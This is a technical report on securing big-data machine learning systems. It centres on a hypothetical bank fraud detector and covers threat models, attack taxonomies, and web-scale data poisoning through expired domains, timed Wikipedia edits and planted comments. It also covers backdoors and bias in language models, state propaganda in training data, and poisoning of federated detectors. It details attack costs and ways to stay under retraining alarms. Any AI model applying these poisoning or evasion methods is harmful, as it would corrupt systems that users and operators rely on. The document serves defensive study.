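# Securing machine learning systems built on big data: how they are attacked and how they are defended

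## The parts of a machine learning system built on big data, and who attacks them

A smart information system combines artificial intelligence, in practice mostly machine learning, with big data. Examples include spam filters, product recommendations, malware scanners and software that flags card payments that look fraudulent. Instead of a programmer writing a rule that a large payment from a new country is suspicious, a machine learning algorithm processes millions of past payments and adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model separates fraudulent payments from honest ones reasonably well. Big data here means the networks, storage and computer clusters around the model, which collect and prepare more records than people could read.

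The term comes from SHERPA, an EU-funded project on ethics and human rights. Eleven organisations from six countries launched it in May 2018, according to *When AI, big data, ethics and human rights converge*, an article on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The project's report on security appeared in 2019. Patel (2019) published excerpts from it in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI* for F-Secure, a security company that took part in the project.

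The combination matters for security because it lets outsiders change how a system behaves without breaking into it. A conventional payment system does what its programmers wrote, so an attacker must find a flaw in the code or a way to change it. In a smart information system, the decisive part of the logic comes from data, and much of that data comes from people whom the operator does not employ and cannot vet, such as customers, merchants or anonymous website visitors. SHERPA's *Security Issues, Dangers and Implications of Smart Information Systems (SIS)* gives this dependence on untrustworthy data as one reason why such systems often have a much broader attack surface (all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out).

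Frequent retraining makes matters worse. Operators retrain because shoppers and fraudsters change their habits, so a model fitted to last year's data becomes less accurate. But a test covers only the model that was tested, and a retrained one may behave differently on the same inputs. SHERPA therefore warns that assumptions based on testing "may be highly unreliable" for systems that train more or less continuously. Nor can anyone simply read the new model to see what changed, as they could with a rule. Attackers have already tried to exploit retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) recounts how spammers, in around 2016, sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through.

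### A bank's fraud detector

A hypothetical bank screens card payments for fraud. Every payment produces a record of the account, the merchant, the sum, the time and the device. These records arrive in a continuous stream, and the bank writes them to a data lake, a large store that keeps records in their original form. A scheduled program reads the lake and computes features, the numbers the model uses, such as how many payments the account made in the past hour or how far the sum exceeds the customer's usual spending. The features go into a table with one row per payment. Each row also has a label, "fraud" or "honest", which the bank takes mostly from customers' complaints. Labels can arrive weeks late, and some fraud is never reported.

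Each night a training cluster, a group of computers that share one large job, trains a new model on the recent rows. Training means adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The cluster saves the result as a file in a model registry, which keeps every version and records when the bank trained it and on what data. The newest approved version then goes to the query interface, the service that receives each new payment from shops' payment systems. There the model makes predictions with its parameters fixed. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each payment, and the bank blocks the payment if the score is too high.

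Engineers call this chain from collection to use a pipeline, but the bank's is closer to a loop, because each payment the model scores joins the data used to train the next version. Patel describes how attackers can exploit such a loop in systems that flag records far from the norm, such as card-fraud detectors. They submit records that are slightly odd but still pass, the next retraining slightly shifts what the system treats as normal, and they then submit records that are a little odder.

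A simplified calculation shows what decides whether this works. Suppose that honest payments at some shop average €50, that the detector flags anything more than €100 above the recent average, and that a gang always pays the largest sum that still passes. If the gang makes up a fraction *p* of the shop's payments, the average settles where

average = (1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (average + 100),

which gives an average of 50 + 100 × *p*/(1 − *p*). At a busy supermarket, where the gang might supply 1% of payments, the average creeps up by about €1 and stops there. At a small online shop where the gang supplies half of them it rises to €150, and payments of €250 go through. So patience alone gets the gang very little in this model, and most depends on the share of the data it can supply. F-Secure's researchers later put defences against poisoning to an experimental test, which Patel (2021), in *A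 study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, reported.

Data and model files pass between these parts, and the bank needs to know that nobody has altered them on the way. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer considered sound. *A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hash alone is not enough, because if the file and its hash travel unprotected, an attacker can replace both, and the new hash will match the new file.

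A digital signature closes that gap. The training cluster keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign the hash of each model file. The query interface holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A valid signature proves only who signed the file and that the file has not changed since. If the gang's payments were already in the feature table when the bank signed it, the signature is valid even though the table is poisoned. To address that problem, the bank needs provenance, a record of where each batch of data came from and what happened to it afterwards.

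### Writing a threat model

Nobody can say whether the detector is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model is a short statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In its recommendations to developers, SHERPA calls "careful and comprehensive threat enumeration" a prerequisite for designing protection that works.

Attackers' goals vary. A thief with a stolen card wants a single payment approved, whereas a gang wants a whole class of payments to pass for months. A rival firm might want a copy of the model without the expense of building one. Patel also describes a blackmailer who uses a medical system to learn about a politician's illness, and someone with a grudge against the bank may only want its customers' cards to be refused.

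Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries and see the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. Few outsiders will ever have white-box knowledge of a bank's model, but defenders study white-box attacks because a defence that withstands them does not depend on a secret that an employee could leak.

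Another reason not to rely on secrecy is that an attacker can send queries to a hidden model, train a substitute on the answers, use full knowledge of the substitute to work out an attack on it, and then try that attack on the original. Patel notes that this often succeeds even when the two models differ in architecture and training data, provided they are of similar complexity. Other black-box methods search for a deceptive input by querying the target directly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. How well the need for queries protects the bank depends on its interface. Sending 1,000 queries costs money and leaves a trail if each must be a real card payment, but takes only an afternoon if merchants have a free test mode that returns exact scores.

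For access, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, and each has a counterpart at the bank:

- control of training data, which any customer has to a small degree by making payments
- control of the model, for instance through write access to the registry
- control of the inputs at prediction time, which a fraudster has by choosing the sum, the shop and the hour
- control of source code, including the code of free libraries that the cluster runs
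- query access, meaning the ability to send payments and observe what comes back
- the "label limit", really a restriction, which records whether the attacker can also decide how the bank labels the poisoned records

The bank is vulnerable on the last point because its labels come from complaints. If a gang pays from its own accounts and never complains, the bank labels its frauds "honest".

Here is a possible threat model for that gang. It wants gift-card payments of up to €200 to pass for at least a month. It knows that the bank retrains nightly, but doesn't know the features or the algorithm. It controls 300 customer accounts and two small shops, and it can't read or write anything inside the bank. The gang therefore can't steal the data lake or swap the model file, but it could poison the training data through the stream. The bank should first check what share of all gift-card payments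 300 accounts could produce. If the gang has an accomplice with write access to the registry, that share no longer matters, because the accomplice can install any model the gang likes.

Such a list can start from ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, the American non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, recommends it for threat assessments and for exercises in which a firm's own staff play the attacker. According to MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), some of the case studies in ATLAS come from real attacks and others from realistic exercises, so the number of entries doesn't show how often criminals use these techniques.

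Criminals' methods can also be cruder than the research literature suggests. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which passes images it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to deceive the detector, using cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. This is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones, because an image that fooled the detector completely would not have been among those the researchers examined.

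### Two vocabularies for the same attacks

SHERPA sorts attacks into four classes. In Patel's account, confidentiality attacks expose the data behind a model, for instance by revealing whether a particular record was in the training set. Integrity attacks tamper with training data to make the model behave incorrectly. Availability attacks alter an input, without changing the model, in a way that people don't notice but that causes the model to make a mistake, as when stickers on a road sign cause a self-driving car to misread it. Replication attacks copy the model.

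The other common scheme is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks on predictive systems, such as a fraud detector, into three classes according to what the attacker damages. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong outputs that the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth class, misuse, which covers attempts to get around a developer's restrictions on a model.

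Most researchers use "evasion" to mean crafting an input that a working model gets wrong. SHERPA calls this an availability attack, because a correct verdict is no longer available, while NIST calls it an integrity violation. In ordinary security work, availability means that a service is up and responding. An engineer who reads "availability attack" in that sense may buy spare servers, which do nothing against a payment disguised to fool the model. NIST's usage is closer to the ordinary one, and from here on this report uses "availability" and "integrity" as NIST does.

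The other classes don't match exactly either. SHERPA always treats poisoning as an integrity attack, but NIST divides it between two classes. Poisoning violates integrity if the gang's own payments get through, and availability if the model becomes so bad at everything that the bank has to switch it off. NIST calls SHERPA's replication "model extraction" and counts it as a privacy compromise, even though it is the theft of a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where security specialists would say "confidentiality". NIST also includes the energy-latency attack, which fits none of SHERPA's four definitions. In this attack, someone slows the service for everybody by sending inputs that take unusually long to process.

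Neither scheme is enough for a whole pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Yet an attacker who stole a password to the data lake would get every customer's payment history without using any machine learning, and the bank would face a set of legal duties. Attackers do target these platforms. In *MITRE ATLAS*, Liaghati (2025) included attacks on the hosting of AI systems, as distinct from the models, among her recent examples.

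SHERPA judged in 2019 that many of these dangers existed only in academic experiments, but incidents have since been documented. For example, Vassilev and colleagues report more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify people's identity.

The table below sets out the main attacks on the fraud detector, in the order in which a payment travels through it.

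| Part | Attack | Access it needs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction stream | Data poisoning with payments that shift the model's notion of normal | Customer accounts or shops under the attacker's control | Later frauds of a chosen kind pass, or the model blocks many honest payments |
| Data lake | Theft or alteration of stored records | A stolen password or a badly configured store | Payment histories leak, or training data changes unnoticed |
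| Feature table | Backdoor: rows that carry a chosen trigger and the label "honest" | Write access to the table or to the program that fills it, and the ability to make payments with the trigger | Any payment with the trigger passes, while the model works normally otherwise |
| Training cluster | Tampering with the training code or a borrowed library | Control of source code, or an administrator's account | Every new model is faulty, even when the data is clean |
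| Model registry | Replacement or theft of the model file | Write access to replace it, read access to steal it | The bank runs the attacker's model, or the attacker gains white-box knowledge |
| Query interface | Evasion | The ability to make payments and see which ones pass | Individual frauds go through |
| Query interface | Model extraction | Many queries, preferably answered with exact scores | The attacker has a copy on which to rehearse evasion |
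| Query interface | Membership inference | Queries, and a full record of the payment in question | An outsider confirms that a certain person made a certain payment |
| Query interface | Energy-latency attack | Queries only | Honest payments wait or fail |

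## Choosing and checking data taken from public sources

The bank's fraud detector learns from the bank's own payments, but many models need data that no single firm has. Suppose the bank also wants a model that estimates from a merchant's website whether the shop is genuine. To learn what ordinary shops look like, the model needs millions of pages and pictures from the open web. Collectors gather these with crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save copies, or start from a dataset that somebody else has compiled. Either way, anyone who can put words or pictures on a web page, including a gang that runs fake shops, has some chance of getting them into the training set without needing access to the bank's systems.

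Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature assumed an attacker could already modify the training data. They investigated how an outsider could gain that ability and found two cheap ways.

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and a caption for each picture, because storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and copyright and privacy law restrict who may redistribute them. Everyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then an address may lead to a different picture from the one the dataset's compiler saw. Carlini and colleagues call the exploitation of this difference split-view poisoning.

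The easiest way to replace pictures in a dataset published as a list of web addresses and captions is to buy expired domain names. The owner of a website only leases its name, and when the owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve any picture at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are in the published list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

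Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets in 2022 for expired domains that were on sale, and later priced those domains. Buying enough of them to control 0.01% of a dataset's images typically cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.01% and 0.61% of a dataset according to the paper's table, or between 0.02% and 0.79% according to its text. Older lists were generally more exposed, but $1,000 already bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because the compilers had taken almost a year to collect it and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

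An attack on an old list of image links matters only if people still download the images. To see whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains listed in each dataset, served no images, and logged who requested them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also simulated the damage on their own copy of LAION-400M. For the label "apple", for instance, they would pick 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on domains for sale, then replace all those images with the same unrelated picture. The captions for each label made up 0.00025% of the dataset. They did this for ten labels at once and trained an image-recognition model on the result, which gave the chosen picture the false label in 60% of cases. A second version, using captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, made an image generator's safety filter reject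 harmless pictures in 90% of cases.

The study's other attack, frontrunning, works on sources that anyone can edit but where moderators soon undo vandalism. Wikipedia is the main example. Developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia rather than on the live site, and at the time of the study these snapshots appeared twice a month. A malicious edit that is online when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot for good, even if an editor removes it from the website ten minutes later.

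The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given article, and Wikipedia made this easy to predict. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and its start time was public. If it reached an article seven hours into one run, it would reach it about seven hours into the next. Most of the researchers' predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes, and 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Combining the distributions of prediction errors and reversion times, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The team made no edits, for ethical reasons, and its estimates don't account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone editing at such a rate. The results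 are therefore stronger evidence that an attacker could poison a few hundred chosen articles than that one could poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

To check whether anyone had already used the domain attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one in one dataset, owned by a speculator who showed advertisements on it, and none in LAION-400M.

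### Comments planted on other people's pages

Buying domains works only against datasets published as lists of web addresses, and Wikipedia supplies a small part of the text that language models learn from. Most of that text comes from general crawls, especially Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could get text into these crawls by using automated tools to post comments on ordinary websites.

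A comment has to clear several hurdles before a model trains on it. The page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software strips the page down to plain text, and the page must then pass the filters with which developers remove junk. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of each step, given the one before, and multiplied:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extracted) × P(not filtered out)

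For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real websites, they then replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own short texts, of 37.5 words on average, and ran the copies through the tools and filters that produced Dolma 3, an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. About 5.5% of those survived the filters, so the estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead.)

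Graf and colleagues calculated how many attempts it would take to reach 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors in language models. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000 attempts, and the table shows what happens to them at each step of the chain.

| Step | Share that passes | Left of 190,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
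| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes rule-based filters, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

In most of the 190,000 "attempts", the attacker would find nowhere on the page to write. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which a spammer could easily do.

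Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker. It counts comment sections even if they require an account or a moderator's approval. In a separate tally, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. The simulation leaves out spam protection on the server and assumes that the crawler collects the page before anyone deletes the comment. It covers one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

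The filters let so much through because they score whole pages. A good article about hiking keeps its high score when someone adds two lines of nonsense underneath. One test comment with the false claim that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed the quality filter comfortably. The share of comments that passed did not rise significantly when a language model rewrote them over several rounds to get more of them past the filters.

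Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements does not work as a way to get text into crawled data, although anyone with a little money can place text on thousands of sites through an advertising exchange. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a visitor's browser would fetch any advertisements, and the team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside frames that the browser keeps separate from the page, so their text did not end up in the page's own text. A small share of slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it.

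Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled text in cleaner prose. This removes most attacks that depend on exact wording. When Graf and colleagues had pages rephrased paragraph by paragraph, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

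The team therefore focused on such claims when testing whether the poison changes a model. They trained language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included texts favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence favouring one company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model should assign the higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's chosen company about half the time.

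The largest model preferred the attacker's company in 52.5% of cases without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Instruction tuning, which trains a raw model on example conversations so that it answers questions helpfully, removed most of the effect. After tuning, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 54.0% of cases at 0.1% poison, against 51.3% without poison. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest less than 15%. Texts without question-and-answer labels, which would be hardest to filter out, had no lasting effect on the largest model.

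These results make the figure of 190,000 less alarming. The 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor with a trigger, but rewriting removes that kind of poison. Claims survive rewriting but need far more text. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments), or 40 per parameter. Even the lowest dose, 0.001%, comes to some 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues planted. Only about 4% of posted comments reach the training set, so an attacker would have to post around 260,000, and tuning would then remove most of the effect. A developer who skips rewriting remains open to the 250-document backdoor.

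### Propaganda and protest

Apart from commercial spammers, two groups have shown an interest in what models learn from the web: states that spread propaganda and artists who object to the use of their work.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish more than 3 million pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to influence large language models. According to its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group inferred that this was the network's purpose because the sites were so unpleasant to use that people did not seem to be the intended readers. That is a reasonable guess but weak proof, and the group itself wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet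 with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

More direct evidence comes from leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under American, British and EU sanctions. Lautman, relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, writes that the plans include imitations of Wikipedia and other reference sites, built so that crawlers would copy them into AI datasets. One operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, they show that the firm intended to influence AI systems, but not whether it succeeded.

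It is hard to tell from a chatbot's answers whether a planted false claim has reached its training data, because the chatbot may have just found the claim through a web search. News coverage often confuses the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to "training data" in its headline, but quotes NewsGuard, the company behind the findings, on the "retrieved data" of chatbots. An operator can block a website from live search within minutes, but a claim learned in training stays until someone retrains the model. A simple first test is to switch off web search and ask again.

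Most of the evidence about Russian sites concerns live search. In April 2025, researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about known Kremlin claims for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% referred to the Pravda network, usually with a warning. Nearly all the references came in answers to narrow questions that reputable media had barely covered. The researchers conclude that such "data voids", rather than grooming, explain the results. The two explanations can overlap, though, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers.

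Later tests found much higher rates on such subjects. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. That figure applies only to topics where a void existed. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. It found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of answers in Latvian. The researchers attribute such gaps mainly to how the assistants search.

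*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for training itself. The team compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. The team then further trained Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on scripted articles. After only 6,400 of them, when asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.

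That experiment shows that such text can shift a model. The evidence for commercial systems is indirect because their training data is secret. Waight and colleagues found that, in countries with less press freedom, models answer more favourably about the government when asked in the country's own language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. People who write in those languages may be kinder to their governments, though Waight and colleagues think state control best explains the results of their six studies. They also believe the influence has so far been unintentional. China's government wrote the articles for Chinese readers, and crawlers copied them along with other web text.

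Artists, by contrast, openly poison training data with Nightshade, a free program that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. Before publishing a picture, the artist uses the program to make small changes to its pixels. A dog in the picture still looks like a dog to a person, but the part of an image generator that turns pictures into numbers represents it as something closer to a cat. A generator trained on enough such pictures begins to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. In the developers' laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion SDXL. Even a dataset of billions of pictures has relatively few of any one subject, and the attack depends on the altered pictures' share of the relevant data, as with the gang's payments at a small shop. The developers present the program as a last resort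 against crawlers that ignore requests to stay away. Because artists control the pages where they publish, they don't need an expired domain or a well-timed edit to plant altered pictures.

### What a collector can do

The bank's staff now have to choose sources for their shop model and decide how to check what comes in.

Listing a hash for each picture stops split-view poisoning. The compiler computes the hash when first collecting the picture, and anyone who downloads it later discards whatever doesn't match. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the compilers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published such hashes, and the researchers added a check to the most popular download program. However, the check also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched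 their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, typically because a website had resized, cropped or re-encoded them. Nearly all of these were probably harmless, since the researchers had searched this dataset for attacks and found none.

A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so using one would keep many slightly altered pictures in the dataset. But it offers little security, because attackers can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original. Hashes are optional in LAION-400M because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. Reviewers of the study objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and three more came out without hashes after they published their warning.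 Hashes also can't detect a Nightshade picture or a planted comment that was there from the start, because it will match its own hash.

Whoever makes the snapshot can counter frontrunning by visiting the articles in random order. Vandalism on English Wikipedia lasted about 2.5 hours on average, so if an article can be visited at any moment within 24 hours, the chance that the visit falls within those 2.5 hours is only about 10%. Random ordering takes almost no effort, but an attacker with many accounts can keep restoring the edit. A more thorough defense is to delay the snapshot's release and apply trusted moderators' corrections first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The data is then a day older, which hardly matters for most training. Neither measure helps against a false statement that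 no moderator notices, and small Wikipedias have few moderators.

The bank could also accept text only from a list of trusted sites, or block known bad ones. A blocklist would miss much of the blocked publishers' text, because it also appears on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain. Carlini and colleagues raise the idea of accepting a claim only if many unrelated sites carry it. This would stop a lone attacker but not a state whose articles appear in hundreds of newspapers, and it would also throw out true claims that few people write about.

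Blocking does the most harm where there is little text to begin with. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb, another open training set. Outlets under state control account for 58.5% of those pages, so dropping them would remove about a tenth of Uyghur text. Filtering by topic is less drastic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes such a filter for Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law suppresses other views, such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights. The filter keeps Russian text on chemistry or cooking, but developers must decide which subjects are suspect.

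Publishers can also skew the data by blocking crawlers. Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets' share of the state-media pages in English crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise from about 60% came after mid-2024, when many independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers and most controlled outlets did not. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on a whole training set is small, but it could be considerable on a subject such as a border dispute. A collector who respects publishers' wishes, as the bank should, may have to pay for licences to restore the balance.

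Defending against planted comments requires a filter that treats visitors' text differently from the page's own text. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, removing comments before extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and flagging new comments. Removing all comments would stop their attack wherever the software recognises the comment section, and since only 3.4% of pages have one, the loss of text would be modest. It would harm the shop model more than most, because customers' complaints in comments and reviews are among the best signs that a shop is fake. It would also remove all the text from forums, where visitors write everything.

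Finally, the bank can have its crawler sign a record of each batch's hash, source and date as the data arrives, which lets the bank detect later tampering in the data lake. The bank has to protect the signing key and keep the original files. Because every legitimate cleaning step changes the data, each step also needs a signed record. For public datasets, Carlini and colleagues propose a similar public log of addresses, captions and hashes, so that anyone can check that they received the same list as everyone else. Signing can't remove poison that was already in a batch, but if the bank learns in June that a gang bought one of its source domains in February, it can use the signed records to find the batches containing pages from that domain, remove those pages and retrain.

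## Limiting what contributors can do to a model that keeps retraining

Many systems besides the bank's fraud detector keep retraining on data from outsiders. Recommendation systems learn from users' clicks, security software learns from the computers it protects, and factory monitors learn from sensors. Their operators can't turn contributors away without losing the data their models need, but they can limit how much any one contributor, or any group that one person controls, can change the model.

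*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist in March 2016, as one of the rare poisoning incidents to make headlines. Tay's failure was easy to see, unlike that of a detector that has slowly learned to accept a certain kind of fraud.

### Slow shifts and fake accounts

Patel calls gradual poisoning a "boiling frog" strategy. He also notes that many operators retrain on a sliding window, such as the most recent 30 days, because training on all past data becomes too expensive. A short window gives recent poison much more influence. Suppose the gang starts to supply half of a small shop's payments. After a month, these make up half of a 30-day window but only about 2% of a two-year window. By the earlier formula for the shop's average payment, a 2% share can raise the average by about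 €2, while a lasting 50% share can raise it by €100. One advantage of the short window is that the poison drops out a month after the gang stops.

Many operators compare each new model with the previous one and hold it back if the two differ too much. A patient attacker can stay below any such limit. If the bank tolerates a change of 2% a night and the gang raises a threshold by 1% a night, the threshold will be 82% higher after 60 nights without triggering an alarm. The bank should therefore also compare each new model with a much older one, and test it on a fixed set of known frauds that customers cannot add to.

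Attackers can exploit sensors in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks and retrain because a plant's normal readings change over time. During training, an attacker who controls some of the sensors can imitate the readings that a later attack will produce. The detector then treats those readings as normal when the real attack comes.

An attacker whose share of the data is too small can increase it by using fake accounts to pose as many independent contributors. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Patel gives the example of an attacker making a browser's auto-complete suggest "fraud" after a company's name. How well a system resists depends largely on how hard it is to create an account. Fake accounts are harder to create at a bank that checks customers' identities than on a website with free registration, where they cost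 almost nothing.

### An attack on a detector of suspicious program launches

Contributors can send their data to a central computer, called an aggregator, or they can keep it and use federated learning. In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a local model on its own data and sends the model, or the changes to it, to the aggregator. The aggregator combines these updates into a global model and sends it back to all the clients. Several banks could train a joint fraud detector this way without showing each other their customers' payments. But because the aggregator doesn't have the clients' data, it can't check an update against the data used to produce it.

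In a 2020 experiment that was part of the SHERPA project, Kirichenko and colleagues showed what a single dishonest client could do to such a system. They simulated the attacks on a simple statistical model rather than attacking a live product, but they used real data, and models of this type are common in security software.

The detector looks for unusual pairs of programs in which one starts the other. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command line, but Word hardly ever starts the command line. When it does, the likely cause is a malicious document received by email. Rare programs are less worrying, because software updates and installers launch them all the time. The detector therefore needs a score that is low only when two common programs form a rare pair.

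The researchers based the score on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more or less often two things occur together than chance would suggest. If program A starts program B *n*(A,B) times, A starts *n*(A) programs in all, other programs start B *n*(B) times in all, and there are *N* launches altogether, then

score(A,B) = [*n*(A,B)/*N*] ÷ [(*n*(A)/*N*) × (*n*(B)/*N*)] = *n*(A,B) × *N* ÷ [*n*(A) × *n*(B)].

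A score of 1 means A starts B as often as expected by chance, and a score near 0 means the pair is suspiciously rare. Pointwise mutual information is normally the logarithm of this ratio, but *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, SHERPA's follow-up report on defences (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020), leaves out the logarithm and adds small constants to the counts.

The detector then ranks all launches by score. The top 90%, the most ordinary, fall into category 1. Launches between the 1st and the 10th percentile fall into category 10, those between the 0.1th and the 1st into category 20, and so on up to category 90 for the most suspicious.

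In the experiment, 247 computers each recorded one day of launches and sent the aggregator a table with a count for every pair. The aggregator added up the tables to produce a global model containing 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 distinct pairs, and every client received a copy. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over one client and wanted a particular suspicious pair to look ordinary everywhere after the next update. The attacker could read the current global model but didn't know what the other clients would send next.

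In the simplest attack, the attacker reports extra launches of the target pair. The formula shows why a small number can be enough. Suppose A starts 100,000 programs and B starts 50,000 times. Chance would predict about 222 launches of B by A, so a pair seen only once scores 0.0045, and about 220 invented launches raise the score to roughly 1. If the counts for A and B were both twenty times higher, reaching that score would take around 89,000. In the experiment, a few hundred or a few thousand invented launches were enough when one of the two programs was fairly uncommon. These hardly stand out, because an average client reported 91,007 launches a day. The attack worked in about half of the cases when the researchers used the exact number they had calculated, and in every case when they added 20% to allow for the other clients' unknown contributions.

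Another attack lowers the counts of A and B by reporting negative numbers of launches. It succeeded in 70% of cases when the goal was category 1 and in 80% when the goal was category 20. Sometimes it overshot, which made the score negative and put the target pair in category 90.

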